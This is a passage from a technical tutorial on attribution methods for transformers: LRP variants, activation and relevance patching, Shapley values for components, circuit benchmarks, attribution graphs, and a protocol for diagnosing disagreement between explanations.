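Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule failing for finite changes. The inequality they print to show this is an equality, because the change in the intermediate quantity cancels, so finite changes do combine correctly along a simple chain of functions. The problem arises when several inputs feed into one nonlinear unit, as in their example.

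### What has to be divided in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, in which attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score for how much the first should draw on the second. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

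LRP therefore needs rules for three new operations: multiplying attention weights by values, the softmax, and multiplying queries by keys. The epsilon rule does not directly cover any of them, because the quantities that would be fixed weights in an ordinary layer also depend on the input.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are the single numbers 10 and 2. Their attention scores are 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 3/4 and 1/4, so the output is 7.5 + 0.5 = 8. Three methods divide this output as follows:

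| What receives relevance | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Value of token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Query | 1.65 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Keys | 1.65 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Sum | 11.30 | 8 | 4.82 |

Gradient times input overcounts because it credits the values with the whole output and then credits the query and keys as well. Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation, usually called CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. Relevance is then conserved because all of it goes to the values, but the query and keys receive none, even if they are the reason the head attended to token 1 rather than token 2.

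*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the output's relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, so each gets 4 in the example. It then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax using the equivalent of gradient times input. Only 0.82 of the 4 remains after this step, and AttnLRP splits it equally between the query and the keys.

The softmax can account for the missing 3.18. Arras and colleagues note that a softmax still produces positive weights when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias term, which can absorb relevance. The absorbed relevance can be read as the part of the attention that does not depend on the scores, but this reading has limits. Adding 1 to both attention scores changes their relevance from (0.82, 0) to (1.57, −0.75), even though the weights and the output stay the same.

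Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide a token's activations by a measure of their overall size. Scaling all the activations up or down hardly changes the result, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times input therefore loses almost all relevance in these layers. With a variance of 1 and a typical stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of it remains. They fixed this by treating the divisor as a constant, and AttnLRP does the same.

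These rules take little programming. CP-LRP can be implemented by treating the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, then computing gradient times input as usual. Arras and colleagues derived a similar shortcut for AttnLRP. Gradient times input gives the full amount to each factor in a product of two factors, so halving the gradients at that product gives each factor half.

Conservation can still fail at positional encoding, the signal that carries each token's place in the text. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore this signal and so lose the relevance that belongs to it.

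Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by deleting parts of the input in order of their scores, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measuring the difference between the two effects on the output. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted words in Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, IG 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. For an image classifier, the rule used in the ordinary layers mattered more than the treatment of attention. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. KernelSHAP scored 4.71 and was too slow to run on the larger language models.

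### Adjusting the split

Giving half to each factor is a convention. *Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) lets the user choose the shares. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the method under another name. The method starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backwards through the network. At each point, it produces a new vector showing which direction in the activations there would support the target. The score of a token or component is the product of that vector and its actual activation.

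By default, the method gives half of an attention head's relevance to the values, a quarter to the query and a quarter to the keys. It passes the query and key shares back through the softmax using the same approximation as AttnLRP, so its default division in attention matches AttnLRP's. In the gated feed-forward layers of recent models, one computed quantity is multiplied by another to control how much of it gets through, and the method also divides relevance equally between these two factors.

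Jantsch and colleagues tested different shares on a set of factual sentences. Input scores did best in deletion tests when 50–70% of the relevance followed the content, meaning the values and the quantities that the gates control. Scores for internal components did best at about 20%. They chose 50% as a compromise. The best split depends on whether one wants to rank inputs or internal components, which is evidence against treating any fixed split as correct.

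On a reading-comprehension dataset, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. It agreed fairly well with patching on a task about completing sentences with the right name. The correlation across 1,024 attention heads was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. In deletion tests of input scores on Llama 3.1, it beat attention-based methods, IG and several others on all three datasets. But these comparisons did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so they do not show whether the new method improves on earlier forms of LRP.

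The input scores do not add up to the target logit, because the softmax step absorbs some relevance, as it does in AttnLRP. On a measure where 0 means perfect agreement, the gap was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

### One product, several explanations

Achtibat and colleagues proved that splitting relevance equally among two or more factors multiplied in one step gives the Shapley value with a zero baseline. Equal splitting becomes a problem when a network multiplies in stages.

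*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relevance LRP assigns to an input can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. Its example is the product x1x2x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1x2)x3, the final multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the intermediate product, which then passes 6 each to x1 and x2. If it computes x1(x2x3), x1 gets 12, and x2 and x3 get 6 each.

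| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x1x2)x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, x1(x2x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, one three-way product | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley value or IG from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Each two-way split gives the correct Shapley values for that step, but combining the splits does not give the Shapley values for the whole product. Deep SHAP fails here for the same reason. Averaging the scores over all three ways of pairing the factors, including (x1x3)x2, recovers the Shapley values (8, 8, 8).

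CP-LRP also has this problem. Its rule for products treats one factor as a constant and gives all the relevance to the other. For x1x2x3, it would give all 24 to a single input, and which one depends on each factor's role in the network.

Even the way a programmer writes the code can affect the scores. *DynamicLRP*, a method from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), passes relevance from one operation to the next along the graph of operations that standard neural-network software records. If such a tool splits products equally, writing x1 * x2 * x3 in Python produces the scores (6, 6, 12), because Python multiplies from left to right.

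You et al. then looked for the effect in a trained network. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so that the order of multiplication cannot affect the output. Two versions of the network shared the same weights, but one multiplied the queries by the keys first and the other multiplied the keys by the values first. Both classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy.

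The average correlation between the two networks' scores was 1.00 for both IG and leave-one-out, but 0.79 for AttnLRP. This confirms that AttnLRP is not implementation invariant. It is harder to judge from the experiment how much this matters in practice, because the softmax between the two multiplications in ordinary transformers prevents this particular reordering.

Neither method agreed well with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's average correlation with it was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other, while IG's was −0.37 for both. So although IG is implementation invariant, its scores did not reliably indicate what happens when a pixel is removed. You et al. divided each set of scores by its sum before computing the correlations. This reverses the scores' signs whenever the sum is negative, so the negative averages are hard to interpret.

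### CP-LRP, AttnLRP and leave-one-out

You et al. also tested real attention with a softmax, using BERT, a 12-layer transformer. The datasets were SST, which contains short extracts from film reviews, and IMDB, which contains longer reviews. They compared each token's LRP score with the change in the logit when they masked only that token. They also ran deletion tests, in which a higher score means better separation of relevant from irrelevant tokens.

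| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Deletion-test score |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP tracked leave-one-out much better on SST, but the difference on IMDB was negligible. You et al. suggest this is because longer texts contain more features that carry the same information. In their insertion and deletion tests, CP-LRP did slightly worse than AttnLRP on SST but better on IMDB, so their claim that it lags behind holds only for SST.

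Agreeing with leave-one-out does not guarantee a good score in deletion tests. On IMDB, leave-one-out itself scored only 3.14 in the deletion test, less than half the score of either form of LRP. This may be partly because the test deleted blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed one token at a time. Leave-one-out also undervalues repeated information, such as when a review says three times that a film is dull.

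You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement to the softmax rule for two reasons. First, softmax spreads its weight evenly when all the scores are equal, and LRP then assigns relevance that reflects this default rather than evidence in the text. Second, the rule relies on the gradient at the actual scores, which may be a poor predictor of the large change caused by removing a token.

To locate the problem, they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. On IMDB, however, switching just the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The results show that the treatment of attention matters on SST. But the switch both removes the softmax rule and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half, and the results cannot separate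 the effects of these two changes.

The SST result is a reason to prefer CP-LRP for finding the single word whose removal would most weaken a prediction, though computing leave-one-out directly is safer when the text is short. CP-LRP is a poor choice for finding out why a head attended to a particular word, because it assigns no relevance to the query and keys.

### Should the scores depend on the implementation?

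Sundararajan and colleagues regard implementation dependence as a defect. They define attribution as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and that definition does not refer to how the network is built. The opposing view is that an explanation of a mechanism should change when the mechanism changes. Two students can reach the same answer by different methods, and a teacher who wants to understand their reasoning needs to know which method each one used.

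The product x1x2x3 is a good test of this reply because its two versions have different mechanisms. At (2, 3, 4), one network first computes x1x2 = 6, and the other first computes x2x3 = 12. Activation patching could reveal the difference. If a researcher holds the intermediate result at 1, the first network outputs x3 and the second outputs x1.

The scores (6, 6, 12) and (12, 6, 6) reflect the order of multiplication, but only someone who already knows the network could infer that order from them. An input gets 12 if its relevance passes through one multiplication and 6 if it passes through two. In the first network, x1 and x3 matter equally in any practical sense, since doubling either doubles the output and setting either to zero makes the output zero. Most readers would nevertheless conclude from the scores that x3 matters twice as much as x1.

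Different mechanisms also often get the same scores, contrary to the reply's assumption. The two networks for the minimum, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), work differently at (1, 3), yet the epsilon rule gives (1, 0) for both. The scores must match because the epsilon rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and that product depends only on the function wherever the gradient exists.

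The same is true of the two ReLU networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used as evidence against LRP. One subtracts 1 before a ReLU and the other subtracts it afterwards. At (3, 1), both networks output 1, and the epsilon rule returns (3, −1) for both, with the remaining −1 assigned to the bias term. If the rule leaves out the bias term and divides all the relevance between the inputs, the scores add up to the output, but they are (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. In this example, conserving relevance among the inputs breaks implementation invariance. Their objection therefore applies to some LRP rules and not to others.

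The reply is stronger for scores given to hidden units. In the first version of the product, LRP gives a relevance of 12 to the intermediate result x1x2, which the second version never computes. A researcher studying the mechanism would want to know about this difference, and relevance patching uses LRP to score internal components. For input scores, implementation dependence is hard to defend when the implementations differ only in the order of multiplication, because a loan applicant's explanation should not change when an optimisation leaves every prediction the same. In linear attention, engineers choose between the two orders largely for speed, since multiplying the keys by the values first takes less computation for long texts.

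You et al. suggest applying LRP to larger blocks of a transformer, so that the order of operations within a block no longer matters. Researchers already do something similar in image networks when they merge normalisation layers with the layers before them. For x1x2x3, treating the product as one operation is enough, because AttnLRP's rule then gives (8, 8, 8). A whole attention block has no such simple rule, and You et al. leave designing one to future work.

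## Giving credit to internal components instead of inputs

An input score measures how far a network's output depends on one part of the input. A component score measures how much of that dependence runs through one part of the network, such as an attention head, a neuron or a feature extracted from the activity of many neurons. Two networks can have identical input scores even if they use different components to compute their outputs.

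Suppose two networks both compute x1 + x2 with two hidden units, A and B. In the first, A carries x1, B carries x2, and the output adds them. In the second, A computes the whole sum and the output ignores B, so B could be deleted without changing any output. For the input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values of the inputs are (3, 1) in both networks, because both compute the same function. But resetting A to its baseline activation lowers the output by 3 in the first network and by 4 in the second. Resetting B lowers the output by 1 in the first network and doesn't change it in the second.

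### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching is the most direct way to score a component. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom threw the ball to" with the right name, here Anna. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a patch prompt, such as the same sentence with Anna throwing the ball. Store the activations from the patch run.
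2. Choose a target, usually the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom".
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record how far the target falls. Repeat for the other components, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Let n(x) be the activation of component n on the original prompt x, let x′ be the patch prompt, and let L be the target. The score is

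c(n) = L(x) − L(x, with n set to n(x′))

The patch prompt has the same role here as the baseline in input attribution, and it matters just as much. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the patch prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces Anna with a random name, the scores reflect how the model chooses the right name over a random one.

Some researchers instead set the component to zero, to its average or to a noisy value. An activation from another prompt has the advantage of being a value the component actually produces. The combination of activations can still be unnatural, because one component's activation comes from one prompt and the rest come from another, much as marginal Shapley values combine feature values from different rows of a table.

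Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component and each pair of prompts. GPT-2 Small, an early language model that researchers often study, has 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention, so patching every component takes 156 runs per pair. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared the computation that several methods need. Patching took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task, while methods that need one backward pass per example took between 100 and 1,000.

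Researchers can also patch a single connection, or edge, by changing what one component receives from another while every other recipient still gets the original value. This gives finer detail, but a network has far more edges than components.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces all those separate runs with an estimate from the gradient:

ĉ(n) = [n(x) − n(x′)] · ∂L/∂n

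The method takes the gradient from the original run and scores every component using two forward passes and one backward pass. Arora and colleagues note that this is the same as gradient times input, so it fails in the same places, including saturated units and normalisation layers.

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula but swaps the gradient for a coefficient ρ from LRP:

ĉ(n) = [n(x) − n(x′)] · ρ

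Here ρ is the relevance that LRP passes back per unit of activation. Replacing the gradient with ρ takes the same amount of computation. For example, suppose a component feeding a small normalisation layer has activation n = 4, the other components contribute m = 3, and the output is n / √(n² + m²) = 0.8. Attribution patching uses the true gradient, 0.072, while RelP treats the divisor, 5, as a constant and uses 1/5, or 0.2.

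| Patched value of n | True fall in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| −4 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

RelP is exact for the two large changes. For the small one the ordinary gradient is closer, but patching usually makes large changes.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested both estimates on 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models. They measured the correlation between each estimate and the results of real activation patching. Some of their figures:

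| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had essentially no correlation with the effects it was meant to estimate, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. This is the most extreme case in the study. RelP came closer to real patching in 23 of 24 comparisons, but sometimes only slightly. In Qwen2 7B, one of two models much larger than the rest, RelP's correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, and it is unclear how well it would do on even larger models.

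The 0.006 correlation also needs careful interpretation, because this kind of correlation depends heavily on the largest scores. A few badly estimated blocks can bring it close to zero even if the rest are reasonable. The first MLP block is probably one of them, because attribution patching was already known to be unreliable there in GPT-2 Small.

### Shapley values for components

The Shapley value can also divide credit among components, as Neuron Shapley does for neurons. Let v(S) be the output when the components in S compute normally and every other component is fixed at its value from the patch run. Computing this v(S) requires full access to the network's internals, but KernelSHAP's regression works as before, with components in place of features.

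Ordinary patching also fits this framework. Patching one component while the rest work normally is leave-one-out, which measures the effect of adding that component last. Starting from the patch run and restoring a single component measures the effect of adding it first. The Shapley value averages the component's effect over these two positions and all those between.

That average requires a lot of computation. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes. For the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, this is about 10⁴⁷. Sampling random orders reduces the number, as it does for inputs. Each order takes about 156 passes, so a thousand orders for one pair of prompts take about 156,000. In a transformer, the token embeddings also reach the output directly, so the scores add up to the full difference between the two runs only if the embeddings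 count as a component.

A harder problem is that components feed into one another. Here are four ways for units A and B to compute x1 + x2, again at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The inputs have Shapley values of (3, 1) in all four cases.

| How the network works | Patching scores of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: A carries x1, B carries x2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Single: A computes the sum, the output ignores B | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
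| Chain: A computes the sum, B copies A, the output reads B | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Backup: A computes the sum, B adds whatever A leaves out | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Breaking either link in the chain destroys the output, so patching counts the same 4 twice. The Shapley value splits the 4 evenly, giving each link 2. If the chain had four links, each would get only 1, so a component's share depends on how finely the researcher divides the path. LRP would give each link the full 4, because it passes the whole total back from layer to layer. Comparing scores between an early layer and a late one is therefore risky without knowing which convention applies.

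In the backup network, B computes x1 + x2 − A, which is 0 on an ordinary run. If A is reset to 0, B rises to 4 and the output does not change. Patching therefore gives A no credit, even though A produced the entire output on the ordinary run. Attribution patching also gives A none, because the gradient includes B's compensating response. The Shapley value gives B half the credit, although B contributed nothing on that run. It also gives the backup network the same scores as the chain, where both units are necessary.

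Patching A's outgoing edges separately reveals the backup. Resetting only what the output receives from A lowers the output by 4, and resetting only what B receives from A raises it by 4. The two effects cancel when A is patched as a whole. Real models have backups too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) mapped an IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and found that when they disabled the heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over. A low patching score is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

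### Scoring whole circuits

Since components interact, it makes sense to test them in groups. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for a behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, tests how well different methods find circuits for IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. It leaves the circuit working normally, patches everything else, and computes

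faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the difference between two logits, and "nothing" means every component is patched. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit produces the same logit difference as the whole network.

The benchmark repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Finding the components that help the behaviour raises CPR, but a low CMD also requires finding the ones that hinder it.

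Exact edge patching does not always outperform its approximations. It did best on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02 (lower is better). In Qwen 2.5 it scored 0.49, while attribution patching averaged over several steps, as in IG, scored 0.02 or lower. On a network built to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, and exact patching scores each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

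#### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues' method learns a ranking of components directly:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a random number k of components to keep.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger weights for higher scores.
4. Mix each component's normal activation with its patch-run value according to its weight.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the mixed network favours the original answer more strongly, then return to step 2 with another pair of prompts.

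Each training step changes many components together, so the scores can reflect interactions that patching one component at a time misses. With plain gradient descent, the expected result of the first step is a weighted form of integrated gradients, and further training moves the scores away from it. The scores only rank components by importance. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so their sum has no meaning, and they do not divide the output among components as Shapley values do.

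In September 2026 the method led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the whole network at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits produced logit differences several times larger than the network's own, probably because they left out components that push towards the wrong answer. Under CMD, this would be a large error. The training also maximised the logit difference, which CPR measures.

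Arora and colleagues acknowledge problems with CPR. Overshooting at one circuit size can hide a shortfall at another, and large circuits account for most of the area. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it. They therefore added a compactness measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that still favour the right answer. On this measure, for whole components, Matryoshka Attribution scored 0.48 and IG scored 0.47. Matryoshka Attribution is therefore much better than IG at finding components that strengthen an answer, but only about as good at finding a small set that preserves it.

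Their tests on heads and MLP blocks also allow a comparison of the other methods in this section:

| Method | Average CPR on validation tasks |
|---|---|
| Restoring one component at a time | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Patching one component at a time | 1.15 |
| IG with 10 steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

Restoring single components did hardly better than chance, as expected if the behaviours need several components at once, as in the chain. AttnLRP and GIM both beat exact patching with a fraction of the computation. GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), softens the softmax during the backward pass and averaged 1.31.

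RelP's result is modest despite its high correlations with patching, partly because this version treated attention weights as constants, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had not done in their own tests. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, letting gradients flow through the attention weights raised RelP's CPR from 0.25 to 1.41. But the same change lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B, so neither version is reliably better. Also, a method that approximates single patches well can still choose a poor circuit.

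The rankings differ mainly on MLP blocks. Weak gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did but ranked the MLP blocks differently, while exact patching, AttnLRP and the other strong methods gave largely similar rankings to Matryoshka Attribution for both. This fits the RelP study, where attribution patching often did worst on MLP outputs. When two component rankings conflict, patching the MLP blocks directly is a good first check. GPT-2 Small has only 12 of them, so this takes little compute.

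### Tracing features through a replacement model

Heads and neurons may not be the best units to credit, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used SAE features to study how a small model, Pythia-70M, matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on this task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a single backward pass.

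A second part of MIB tests whether a set of features holds one particular concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If the features do hold the carry, replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On tests of this kind, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. Features can therefore make a circuit shorter without matching the concepts a researcher has in mind.

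#### What an attribution graph contains

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used learned features to draw attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind one output on one prompt. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that approximates the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substituted these features for the MLP blocks to build a replacement model.

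The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The method holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed at their values on that prompt. This makes every direct effect between features linear, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended where it did. CP-LRP also holds these values fixed and has the same limitation.

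An attribution graph sometimes leaves out the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it could not show how the model identified that option as correct. Further investigation found features that seem to respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role.

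#### From the replacement to the model

Claims from a graph apply directly to the replacement model, which is a different network from the original. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To avoid easy cases, the researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. When they study a particular prompt, they add error nodes to make the outputs match exactly, but this match does not show that the two networks work in the same way. In one graph, a single group of early features about Copenhagen took the place of what may be a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the original.

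The graph needs to be tested against the original model. For 36 + 59, it showed one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, though adding 6 and 6 in the last place would give 92. The separate paths seem to be real, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens when they are changed.

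Broader tests gave similar results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original model responded in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers kept attention fixed during their interventions and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, both of which make agreement with the graph easier to find.

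The graphs are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets users produce a graph and then check it by setting features to chosen values. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that software increasingly finds the important components, but working out what they do still largely takes human analysis.

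Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even the circuits that pass these tests only partly describe the model's computation. They consider a better treatment of attention one of the most important directions for future work. Error nodes can be just as serious a gap. In one case, the model refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malware. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

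## Finding out why two explanations disagree

Two explanations of one prediction can disagree because someone computed them with different settings, because at least one of them is a noisy estimate, or because the methods divide credit differently. Differences in settings and noise are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to rule them out first. Sarpong and Commey recommend a short protocol of this kind. A fuller version has six steps:

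1. Make both methods explain the same target.
2. Divide the input into the same features.
3. Use the same baseline or background set, and the same value function.
4. Treat signs, and the scores within each token, in the same way.
5. Rerun each method with new random seeds and with more samples or integration steps.
6. Look for the cause of whatever difference is left.

It helps to change one setting at a time and note how much of the gap closes.

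### Start with the target

Suppose a model computes the logit 4x1 + 2x2 − 3, converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, and returns the probability. At the input (1, 1), the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.953. At the baseline (0, 0), the logit is −3 and the probability is 0.047.

| Method | Scores on the logit | Scores on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (4, 2) | (0.684, 0.222) |
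| Integrated Gradients | (4, 2) | (0.603, 0.302) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 2) | (0.181, 0.090) |

On the logit, x1 always adds 4 and x2 always adds 2, so the methods agree. On the probability, the output is 0.731 with x1 alone and 0.269 with x2 alone. x1 adds 0.684 whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds 0.222. IG splits the same total rise of 0.905 in the ratio 2 to 1, because the gradient for x1 is twice the gradient for x2 at every point of the path. Gradient times input keeps that ratio but uses only the slope at (1, 1), where the probability has almost levelled off, so its scores add up to only 0.271.

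An analyst who ran KernelSHAP on the probability and IG on the logit would compare (0.684, 0.222) with (4, 2). The two results still differ as percentages, with 76% and 24% for KernelSHAP and 67% and 33% for IG. Running KernelSHAP on the logit removes the gap, but running IG on the probability leaves a gap of 0.08 for each feature. KernelSHAP needs no sampling with only four coalitions, so this 0.08 is a real difference between the methods.

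Mismatched targets are probably common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. One reason they gave was that SHAP scores sum to a probability while LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model.

With several classes, the choice of target can also change the ranking. Suppose x1 raises class A's logit by 2, while x2 raises it by 1 and lowers class B's logit by 3. With A's logit as the target, the scores are (2, 1) and x1 ranks first. With A's logit minus B's as the target, they are (2, 4) and x2 ranks first. If both logits start at 0, the Shapley values for A's probability are (0.198, 0.299), so x2 ranks first there too.

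### Then the features, the baseline and the display

If one method scores pixels and the other scores regions, IG's pixel scores can be added up within each region, because moving a region along the straight path is the same as moving its pixels along it. Shapley values need a new run with the regions as features, and even then the coarser features can create a disagreement. In the earlier example of x1x2x3, grouping x1 and x2 lowered their joint Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/2, but IG's score for the pair stayed at 2/3. It is better to compare the methods on the finer features first when there is enough compute.

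Baselines can differ even when both methods use the same data. KernelSHAP averages the model's outputs over a background set, but people often run IG from the average row. For example, the two methods give different scores for f = x² at x = 3 with a background set containing 0 and 2. KernelSHAP compares the output, 9, with the average of 0 and 4, which is 2, so the score is 7. IG starts from the average input, 1, where the output is 1, so the score is 8. Running IG from each background row and averaging the results also gives 7.

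Some methods measure slopes and others measure contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these local and global attributions, and gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next euro should go into the second investment. But if the person has put 1,000 euros into the first and 50 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 500, and most of the capital comes from the first. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, both measure slopes. Multiplying a slope by the feature's change from the baseline makes it comparable with the methods that measure contributions.

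The last settings to match are the ones that turn raw scores into a ranking or a heat map. A feature with a score of −0.5 outranks one with 0.4 only if the software takes absolute values. In language models, each coordinate of a token's embedding has its own score, and programs combine these scores in different ways. Suppose one token's coordinates score 3 and −2.9, and another's score 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 0.1 and 2, so the second token ranks higher, but taking the length of each vector of scores gives about 4.2 and 1.4, so the first does. Only adding preserves completeness. The same choice comes up when a word consists of several tokens.

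### Rerun each method

Once the settings match, the next step is to compare each method's scores across its own runs. KernelSHAP can be rerun with new random seeds and the same background set, and IG with twice as many steps. LRP returns the same scores every time, so rerunning it gives no new information.

If KernelSHAP's score for a feature ranges from 0.5 to 0.8 across seeds, an IG score of 0.6 is not evidence that the methods disagree. Noise also limits how well two methods can correlate. If two KernelSHAP runs have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, a method that computed the exact Shapley values would correlate with either run at only about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. More samples would raise both correlations. If the correlation between KernelSHAP and IG stays low as the correlation between KernelSHAP runs approaches 1, something other than sampling noise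 must explain the remaining gap.

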